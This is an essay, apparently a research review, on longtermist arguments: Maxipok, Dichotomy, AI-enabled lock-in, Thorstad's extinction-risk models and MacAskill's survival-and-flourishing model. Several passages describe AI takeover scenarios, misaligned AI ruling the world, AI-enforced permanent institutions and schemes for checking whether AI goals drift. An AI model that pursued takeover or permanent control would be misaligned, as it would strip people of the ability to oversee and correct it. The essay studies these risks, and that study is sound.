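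Threats could make things worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If such threats used up even a small share of the future's resources, they could cancel most of its value on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones. Forethought admits that it has not studied the problem deeply. Little has been published on it because learning about threats can make them more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to spread their work. Forethought thinks that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on every view except the linear ones.

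### The case for all or nothing

An average value of 7% could mean that most surviving futures are mediocre, or that 7% of them are nearly perfect and the rest nearly worthless. In the second case, most of the bad futures would be existential catastrophes even though humanity survived, so a longtermist could keep following Maxipok.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the all-or-nothing view that the difference humanity makes to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and that nothing anyone does can produce much in between. Bostrom suggested this in his reply to Beckstead. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons someone might believe it.

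The first view is that any reasonably good civilisation will end up close to the best one. For example, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. The doubts about moral agreement count against this view, and so does the possibility of an immortal dictator, who could discover what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that might change his mind.

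An upper limit on value could also produce two clusters, if nearly every surviving civilisation came close to the limit. But the limit would have to fall within a fairly small range. If it were too high, many futures would fall well short of it, and if it were so low that the present world was already near it, survival would bring no astronomical gain. There also seems to be no limit to how bad things can get, since making a hellish world larger always makes it worse. This would create a long tail of terrible futures, and making those less terrible would be valuable too.

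The third argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of matter and energy. If valorium is typically more than a thousand times better than the other things people are likely to make, any civilisation that makes something else produces almost no value by comparison.

The evidence is mixed on whether the best possible experience could be thousands of times better than the best moments of people's lives. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure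 may follow the same pattern. A difference of thousands of times would also imply that people should give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten neutral years, which is far from obvious.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. This is consistent with *No Easy Eutopia*, which also relies on the best uses of resources being much better than the rest but needs a far smaller gap. If typical uses are a tenth as good as the best, a mostly great future is still hard to reach, although outcomes don't divide into those with nearly all the possible value and those with almost none.

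MacAskill and Assadi give two general replies that apply even if one of the three arguments succeeds. The first is that different groups may divide the universe between them. If valorium is all that matters and the people who want to make it control 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. These people's share could be almost anything, and people today might be able to increase it.

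The other reply is that nobody knows which picture is right, and averaging an all-or-nothing forecast with a more even one gives a forecast that is no longer all or nothing. The exception is if the best futures would be far better in worlds where Dichotomy is true, because those worlds would then dominate the average. The valorium argument has this result on some ways of comparing moral views. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than everything else, and more still to one on which it is ten billion times better. The average never settles on a finite number, which MacAskill and Assadi take as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

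### Objections to the critique of Maxipok

A commenter on the EA Forum argued that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy. The groups' successes and failures would tend to average out, so most surviving futures would have a similar total value. The main task would then be to survive until the division.

Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the share of the universe they devote to it could easily be anywhere from 0% to 30%. With ten thousand, it would nearly always be between 9.4% and 10.6%. Having more groups makes the outcome more predictable, but the average can still change. If better institutions raised each group's chance to 11%, the future would be a tenth better. The groups also might not be independent, since they could inherit the same laws or rely on the same AI advisers.

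In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to how MacAskill and Assadi frame their critique of Maxipok. He argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, which Bostrom called a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He says MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stronger principle, that in the most important decisions the best actions always reduce existential risk nearly as much as any available action could. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just a proof that some exist.

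He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy about lock-ins, which are changes that become effectively permanent. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that have predictable effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These would be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

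If he is right, much of the work called "trajectory change" is existential risk reduction, and the dispute over Maxipok matters less for what longtermists should do. The weak point in his argument is the word "most". A lock-in that halves one factor in the multiplicative model halves the value of the future, which is a huge loss but well short of 90%, and nobody has counted how many plausible lock-ins are that mild.

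Maxipok also has a political advantage. Rival governments may be able to agree not to destroy the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it, and trying to settle that question could look like a grab for power.

### When survival might be worse than extinction

Some people think suffering matters much more than happiness, and on some views of this kind the expected value of humanity's survival is negative. The calculation is simplest if goodness has an upper limit and badness doesn't. Suppose one common-sense utopia comes close to the limit. If all 10²² reachable star systems were filled with as much misery as possible, the loss would be more than 10²² times the most humanity could gain. Even a one in 10²² chance of this would then outweigh all the good that survival could bring.

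MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for bounded views, and most people would agree. An argument in which such a tiny probability overrides everything else is a poor guide to action. Even someone who accepted the arithmetic could work on preventing the terrible futures, a goal that almost every other moral view also supports.

A less extreme position gives suffering more weight than happiness, but not unlimited weight. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things should count roughly four to ten times as much as good ones, after allowing for moral uncertainty. If a civilisation could produce suffering as easily as happiness, its future would be worse than extinction once suffering made up more than 20% of its output at the lower weight, or 9% at the higher one. MacAskill expects suffering to be less common than missed chances to create something good. He therefore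 suspects that improving good futures usually deserves priority over preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

A commenter on the critique doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people with such lives would end them if they could. He made an exception for suffering deliberately created as a threat. But the argument also fails for those who can't choose to end their lives, such as farm animals today and perhaps digital minds, if their owners controlled when they ran.

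### How good could a future run by AI be?

An AI takeover that leaves a future of almost no value is an existential catastrophe, but a future run by AI doesn't have to be worthless. In a footnote, MacAskill allows that a society of AI systems could reach a near-best future if they found the correct moral view and wanted to act on it.

The chance of that depends on how much an agent's starting point affects the moral conclusions it reaches. If humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same conclusions after enough thought, and would act on them, AI systems might do as well as people. If only agents with similar starting points would agree, a future under human control is more likely to contain what humans value. Forethought doubts that humans would agree even among themselves, though, so the advantage might still be modest.

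An AI that seized power would probably produce a worse future than AI systems to which people had carefully handed power. Its willingness to override everyone else's wishes would be some evidence that its other values were bad too. If it ruled alone, as with a human dictator, there would also be nobody left to bargain with it, so trade could not lead to a better outcome. But training on human writing might give the AI some human concerns along with its unintended goals.

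MacAskill's low estimate for surviving futures also affects how much value an AI takeover would destroy. Suppose a human-run future would achieve 7% of the best feasible value. If an AI-run future would achieve 1%, a takeover would destroy six-sevenths of the expected value. If it would achieve 6%, the loss would be only a seventh, apart from the harm to people alive at the time. Greenblatt's view that control by misaligned AI would be much worse fits the first case better, but nobody has a reliable way to choose between them.

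## Can we change the far future other than by preventing extinction?

If survival alone would secure only a tenth of the future's potential value, most of that value is left to gain. But longtermists can gain it only if people can act now to make lasting changes to the far future in a direction they can foresee. Someone could agree that most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of their potential and still think that only preventing extinction has lasting effects.

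### Why extinction seems special

Extinction is permanent, and very little else that people do seems to be. Hutchinson describes a strong tendency for the effects of actions to "wash out", sometimes within years and especially over centuries and millennia. Many people have tried to cause lasting change and failed completely. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen said that an extinct species stays extinct but values and institutions keep changing, so an attempt to nudge them towards the best possible future could easily have no lasting effect. The main exception he allowed was an event that locks the result in.

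A permanent result doesn't prove that anyone changed the far future, because it might have happened anyway. Vasco Grilo, replying to Hutchinson, asked readers to suppose that the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. If the ban would eventually have come without a campaign, the campaign only brought it forward, by perhaps three to ten years on his estimate, and the number of caged hens in a million years would be the same either way.

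MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) sets three conditions for a lasting effect. It must be something that could easily have gone differently, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future in a way we can predict. Human extinction seems to meet all three, provided that a future with humanity is better than whatever would replace it.

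But this defence of extinction work doesn't cover most work on AI takeover, which mainly affects who runs the future. Anyone who thinks that who runs the future matters in the long run has to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to judge whether, say, American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future. A sceptic might answer that human-run futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-run ones, but that answer is weak if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, human-run futures also differ enormously in value.

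### How AI could stop the wash-out

Values and institutions have changed in the past for reasons that advanced AI might remove. Rulers die and their successors have other ideas, foreign armies invade, and soldiers or officials rebel. New technology also favours new ways of life. Farming, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make all these causes of change avoidable. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

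They say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when the range of ways it could plausibly turn out becomes much narrower. Extinction is one example. A locked-in society can still change, because an event could settle which path it follows without preventing change along that path.

MacAskill describes how a single country, company or alliance that dominated the world might make its constitution last forever. It would first train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then make all military and police robots obey the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would start up the original version from time to time to check that their goals hadn't changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of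 Madison and Hamilton.

Extra copies also protect the stored information from small errors. Suppose random damage has a 1% chance of changing a given piece of data in any one copy. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If the institution keeps repairing the damaged copies, errors don't build up over time.

Such a regime wouldn't need loyal human soldiers or officials, and it could afford to watch everyone else. Finnveden and his co-authors calculated that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to keep falling. A rich society could therefore assign a loyal AI to each person, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it was willing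 to give up growth and new technology. They think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, and that aliens are the most likely cause of an interruption. Their claims are about what is possible, and they only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to try it.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him, and who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The historical evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Bryan Caplan judged succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality would therefore matter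 most to a ruler who was already safe from coups, wars and revolutions.

Even mortal rulers could pass on their values if they designed the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what they want. A dictator who did this would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. A free society that designed every new mind to share its current morals could also unintentionally lose a source of moral progress. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may partly work the same way. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to evidence.

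Settling space could make some outcomes permanent even if nobody intended it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them. Auctioning them would give most of them to whoever was richest at the time. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but a civilisation that had already discovered every important technology would have no new weapons left to invent. Settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

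Hutchinson found this more plausible than many other kinds of lock-in, but she expected later, faster probes to overtake the first ones. That might only delay the lock-in, since probes can't travel faster than light, so new ones would eventually stop being much faster than their predecessors.

A group doesn't need all of these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks someone could perhaps achieve it already. On this view, even the framers of the US Constitution might have shaped the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions.

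### Would an AI's values stay the same?

Copying can preserve an AI's original goals perfectly, but an AI that runs a society has to keep learning, and what it learns might change those goals. Humans don't seem to store their values separately from the rest of their thinking, and AGI might not either.

One danger is that an AI comes across an argument that persuades it to abandon its original goal. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that copies of the AI that haven't heard the argument could question those that have, and reject any conclusion that clearly breaks the original rules. But it can be hard to tell corruption from learning. Suppose an AI whose job is to protect democracy concludes, after long study, that its founders' voting rules were undemocratic. It may have drifted, or it may have understood its job better than they did. An institution that worried about this could ban philosophy, or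 even stop all technological and social change. That would probably work, although a society that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

The concepts used to describe a goal can also shift. "One person, one vote" is clear enough in a country of humans, but much less clear if a digital citizen can make a million copies of itself the day before an election. No founder could list all such cases in advance. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing an entire mind that knows what the founders wanted, starting up many fresh copies for each important decision, and showing them the evidence in different orders. If the copies can't agree, the institution can choose an option that is safe but not the best. This process should make rulings more consistent. But if the founders never imagined anything like the case being decided, even a consistent ruling may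 have little to do with what they valued.

Random failures are easier to control than failures with a common cause. If small differences in experience lead one system in a hundred to act strangely, the others can outvote it. Voting fails when many systems go wrong for the same reason, as they would if one argument persuaded them all.

These safeguards also work only if developers can give an AGI the goals they want. If they can't, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

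Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously and has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

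The objections are strongest against the idea that anyone could preserve a complicated set of values exactly for trillions of years. They are weaker against the claim that it matters who holds power when AGI arrives. A regime whose values drift may still rule out most of the futures that were possible before it took over. But the more its values drift, the harder it is for people today to know whether helping or opposing it will make the far future better.

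### Is lock-in more likely than extinction?

MacAskill and Mogensen disagreed about this in Tremlett's symposium, starting when Mogensen asked whether the case for working on better futures depends on significant confidence that something will be locked in soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was more likely than extinction. He expected it to come through AI-enforced institutions, including immortal rulers, or through star systems that are easy to defend.

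He thought most other long-term influence would be indirect, like one billiard ball moving another. For example, legal rights for digital minds might matter in the far future because they affect what later becomes locked in. Mogensen, who thought extinction at least as likely, said a lot might depend on what counts as lock-in.

Neither gave a probability for lock-in. A few months later, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimated that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of our uncertainty about how well things will go, by about a third. He thought most of the reduction would come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

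His argument begins with the arrival of AGI. He cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave it a 77% chance by 2045. If AI then speeds up its own development, a small lead could become a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. Its leaders would have strong reasons to protect their position and, judging by history, would probably try. Mary I of England, for example, had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics.

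Queens Mary and Elizabeth are good evidence that rulers want to make their values permanent, but they are also an example of wash-out, since Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy almost at once. The argument therefore depends on whether new technology would let future rulers succeed where earlier ones failed. That is plausible if AI can replace the people rulers have always depended on, but we have no track record for estimating how often it would work.

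MacAskill's comparison also covers every kind of lock-in, good or bad, and leaves out how many of these outcomes people today could predictably improve, which a longtermist needs to know when choosing what to work on.

### Preventing extinction or postponing it?

The effects of preventing extinction can wash out too. Hutchinson acknowledges that if people survive this decade but die out a few decades later, surviving this decade has no effect on the far future. Ben Millwood, commenting on her post, argued that preventing extinction has a massive long-term effect only if the risk is high now and will later become permanently very low. Otherwise, people are only delaying extinction.

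David Thorstad, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let *v* be the value of each century in which humanity exists, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century. Both stay the same forever. Humanity survives one century with probability (1 − *r*), two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

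*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries of value. At 1%, it is worth 99*v*.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving is worth the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

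The answer does not depend on the level of risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future people would save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, which is far from astronomical.

Thorstad doesn't apply the model to lasting improvements, but the calculation is simple. Making every future century better by a fraction *g* would gain *gv*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1*v*, while making every century a tenth better gains 9.9*v*, or 99 times as much. A permanent improvement of about 0.1% would gain as much as the risk reduction.

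This comparison assumes that the improvement lasts as long as humanity does, but if the wash-out argument is right, it would fade before then. The comparison also leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve, and nobody knows how to make every future century 10% better.

The next table also includes an improvement that has a 10% chance of disappearing each century. The table's last row describes what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a "time of perils", a dangerous period that leads to a much safer one if humanity survives it. The risk-reduction column uses Thorstad's formulas, and the two improvement columns come from further calculations based on his model.

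| Extinction risk per century | Cut this century's risk by a tenth | Make every century a tenth better, permanently | Same improvement, with a 10% chance of washing out each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 1% forever | 0.1*v* | 9.9*v* | 0.8*v* |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 16*v* | 64*v* | 0.6*v* |

In the last row, reducing extinction risk is worth 160 times as much as in the other two, because people who survive the dangerous centuries can expect a very long future. That long future also makes a permanent improvement more valuable, but it adds very little to the value of an improvement that keeps fading, since such an improvement will probably disappear long before the future ends. Extinction therefore deserves its special status if later risk falls and stays low while other effects continue to fade.

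Some well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume very low future risk without making this obvious. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) discusses Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

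In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is again worth only 0.1*v*.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. One form of wisdom would be cooperation between countries, but Thorstad replies that this would not be enough. A country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk if it cared about everyone, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technologies such as AI and bioengineering. Settling other planets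 would protect humanity from asteroids, but a pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. Distance would give real protection only once people had spread across many star systems, which Thorstad expects to take many thousands of years.

These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted. However, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. Many longtermists expect AI to transform the world this century, so this may be the most important version of the argument for them. But an authority that could prevent every catastrophe for millions of years would closely resemble the stable institutions in *AGI and Lock-in*. Anyone who counts on it to make survival permanent should take seriously the possibility that it would make other things permanent too. Millwood similarly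 argues that space settlement might preserve ideas and social structures as well as people.

Survival could still be more secure than anything else. For example, a thousand independent star systems might be very unlikely to all die out, even if each changed its values every few centuries. Millwood accepts that it's reasonable to believe something like this. Anyone who believes it needs to explain why the same technology would protect survival so well but values so badly.

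### Cluelessness

Even if an effect lasts, people may be unable to tell whether it helps or harms in the long run, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Longtermists can't avoid it by ignoring remote consequences, because *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, bases its argument on the claim that all the consequences of our actions matter, whenever they happen.

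Some of this ignorance is harmless. Driving to work delays other drivers by a few seconds, which could change who meets whom. Centuries later, a tyrant or a great scientist might exist because of it. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so a driver can ignore both. In harder cases, there are serious reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Faster economic growth, for example, might make societies more tolerant, but it might also bring dangerous technologies before anyone is ready for them.

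One response to cluelessness is to discount the expected benefit. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of making every future century a tenth better and a 40% chance of making each a tenth worse. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. At an extinction risk of 1% per century, the gain falls from 9.9*v* to about 2*v*, which is still twenty times the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth. But a sceptic might say that nobody has good grounds for choosing 60% over 50% or 40%, and at 50% the expected benefit is zero.

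Preventing extinction requires fewer guesses of this kind. If a vaccine stops a pandemic that would have killed everyone, people know what it achieved, and they only have to judge whether a future with humanity in it is better than one without. But Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Hutchinson's post, called it "incredibly uncertain" whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm in expectation. The answer depends on how much suffering the future would contain and on who would take humanity's place. Matthew Rendall, another commenter, suggested that if most wild animals have lives that aren't worth living, the worst outcome could be that only humans die out, because humans may be the animals' best hope of help.

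Efforts to prevent extinction can also backfire. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that leading researchers who worry about existential risk oppose developing this technology for that reason. Mass surveillance might stop someone from releasing a pathogen, but it could also help whoever runs it stay in power indefinitely.

Trying to improve the far future's trajectory usually requires more assumptions than trying to prevent extinction. Someone who promotes a particular form of government has to predict that it will take hold, survive the arrival of AGI, and make people in the far future better off. Some projects require fewer assumptions, such as trying to stop anyone from gaining permanent power. MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they face little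 pressure to reconsider their views. If so, there is some reason to expect the futures they control to be worse than average, and to try to prevent those futures even without knowing what the best society would look like.

Cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem for promoting specific values than for preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. It seems about as serious for preventing an AI takeover as for preventing a permanent dictatorship. The AI or dictator would control the future, so the long-run benefit of preventing either one depends on whether it would run the future worse than the people it replaced.

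## Does a low extinction risk favour trajectory work at the margin?

Even if people can make lasting changes to the far future, a low extinction risk alone doesn't show that the next dollar should go towards making them. A small risk may be cheap to reduce, and nobody may know how to solve a larger problem. MacAskill's argument for trajectory work uses a two-variable model, which helps show what does and doesn't follow from a low risk.

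### The S and F model

MacAskill divides the expected value of an action into its effects up to 2100 and its effects afterwards. Longtermists think the later effects matter far more, so the model ignores the earlier ones. Its variables are:

- Surviving (S), the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value
- Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future

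The expected value of the future is then

EV = S × F + (1 − S) × (expected value without survival)

MacAskill counts a future as near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on the scale where extinction is 0% and the best feasible future is 100%. The second term is therefore very small, which leaves

EV ≈ S × F

The model assumes that nobody today can change the risk that humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. That risk therefore reduces the value of every option by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison. The model also assumes that F is positive, because raising S would do harm if F were negative. Almost all the value lies in the distant future, so an improvement that fades after a few centuries barely changes F.

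For illustration, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future.

| Change | New S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| S rises by one percentage point | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.001 |
| F rises by one percentage point | 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 | 0.008 |
| The shortfall in S (20%) shrinks by 1% | 0.802 × 0.1 = 0.0802 | 0.0002 |
| The shortfall in F (90%) shrinks by 1% | 0.8 × 0.109 = 0.0872 | 0.0072 |

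One point of F is worth eight times one point of S, and a 1% cut in the shortfall of F is worth 36 times a 1% cut in the shortfall of S. For any values of S and F, the ratio for equal percentage points is S/F, and the ratio for equal proportional cuts is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The second ratio also compares complete solutions. MacAskill (2025) explains in *Introducing Better Futures* that removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

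| S | F | Size of the problem of low F, relative to low S |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill considers the last four rows reasonable, and guesses overall that low F is about 100 times as large a problem as low S. The top row shows a view about as pessimistic as Colbourn's. Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, which makes S 10%, the two problems are the same size if F is also 10%.

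*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out that people in that position can easily overlook actions that change how much survival is worth. They may mistakenly infer that if the future is worth almost nothing without survival, an action's value is roughly proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival.

### Extinction is only part of the shortfall in S

The shortfall in S includes extinction, but also permanent dictatorships that destroy nearly all value and futures run by an AI with worthless goals. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of AI takeover, if a tenth of takeovers led to human extinction, the extinction risk was 2%. But if every takeover produced a worthless future, S would be at most 80%. Someone who misread S as the chance of avoiding extinction would use 98% instead and conclude that low F was 441 times as large a problem as low S, when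 the ratio should be 36.

The threshold of 0.1 percentage points can also change whether the same work counts as raising S or F, even when its value barely changes. Suppose that AI takeover is the only threat, with a 20% chance, and that human-run futures are worth 10%. If an AI-run future is worth nothing, S is 80% and F is 10%. If it is worth 0.5%, a takeover counts as survival, so S rises to 100% and F falls to 8.1%. Preventing all takeovers would add 2 percentage points of value in the first case, entirely by raising S, and 1.9 in the second, entirely by raising F.

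MacAskill accepts that this division can be unintuitive. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but he found that line very blurry.

So a low extinction risk and a low F together don't imply that longtermists should do less to prevent AI takeover.

### From the size of a problem to the next dollar

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse whether longtermists should radically reduce their spending on biological and nuclear risks. The ratio of 36 isn't enough to decide this, because it compares equal proportional progress on two problems and leaves out how much that progress would cost.

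The model multiplies S by F, so raising either by a tenth of its present value does the same amount of good. Moving F from 10% to 11% does eight times as much good as moving S from 80% to 81%, because the first change raises F by a tenth and the second raises S by only an eightieth. Nobody has shown that the two changes are equally hard to make.

The ratio of 36 also depends on how good the best feasible future is. If that future turned out to be ten times better than people had thought, but the future they expected stayed the same, F would fall from 10% to 1%. The ratio would then rise from 36 to 396, although no action would have become more effective.

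A break-even calculation is more useful. Suppose extinction is the only threat to survival and has a probability of 1%, so S is 99%, and F is 10%. Cutting the risk to 0.9% raises S × F by 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. Improving surviving futures would achieve the same gain if it raised F by 0.0001 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.01 percentage points, from 10% to 10.01%.

This means making the whole long-run future 0.1% better in expectation, which is harder than it sounds. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same figure as its threshold for a "grand challenge". Its examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when AGI arrives. A project that raised F by 0.01 points would therefore have to make as much difference as all the decisions people make about the smallest of these challenges.

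A small risk can still be the best one to work on while it is cheap to reduce. Suppose, using invented costs, that $1 billion spent on vaccines and air filters would cut the extinction risk from 1% to 0.9%, and that $1 billion spent on better institutions would raise F by 0.002 points. The vaccines and filters would do five times as much good, even though low F is 891 times as large a problem on these numbers. But if the next cut, from 0.9% to 0.8%, would take $10 billion, the institutions would then do twice as much good per dollar.

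Costs often do rise like this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give an example with a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Making research safer would halve the chance of an outbreak, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

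Raising S makes work on F more valuable, and vice versa. If F doubled, for example, each point of S would be worth twice as much. This is a reason for longtermists as a group to do some of both, even if each person specialises.

### An action can raise S and lower F

The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* that separates an action's existential impact from its trajectory impact is useful when an action has both kinds of impact. In the paper's example, advanced biological weapons have made small terrorist groups able to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction from them this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

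If the future without a world government would be worth 1 given survival, the calculation is:

- Existential impact: (1.00 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall impact: −0.04

Under Maxipok, we should choose the world government because it reduces existential risk, even though it would lower the expected value of the future by about 4%. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed was above 5%.

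The example assumes everyone knows the 5% loss would be permanent. In reality, people would have to compare a visible danger with a forecast about institutions far into the future. The calculation also leaves out people alive today. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and many longtermists would give those deaths some weight in their own right. And if Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, as Cotton-Barratt argues, one case like this doesn't discredit it. But the example does show that we can't judge a drastic safety measure by its effect on risk alone.

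### Which worlds need saving?

So far, the value of F has not depended on whether anyone prevents a catastrophe. Philip Trammell questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). If people prevent a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened, they learn that such a war was a serious possibility in their world, perhaps because people in it are inclined to violence. The future they saved may therefore be worse than the average future.

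MacAskill gives an example with numbers. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well run | Badly run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Value of the future given survival | 19% | 1% | 10% |

Suppose people learn that a catastrophe would have happened if they had not stopped it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that their world is badly run is

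(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

The saved future has an expected value of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so raising S is worth only about a fifth of what it would be if that future were worth 10%. It could be worth even less if a world that came so close to disaster is likely to face another one soon.

How far this argument applies depends on where the risk comes from. An asteroid heading for Earth is no evidence that people govern themselves badly. A failure to align AI might be evidence of that if reckless companies caused it, but alignment might also be so difficult that a careful society would struggle with it. MacAskill mentions a possibility that would reverse the effect. If very capable AI requires much less computing power than people think, progress will be faster and a takeover more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with the same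 resources. He considers this the weaker consideration, though he calls the matter debatable.

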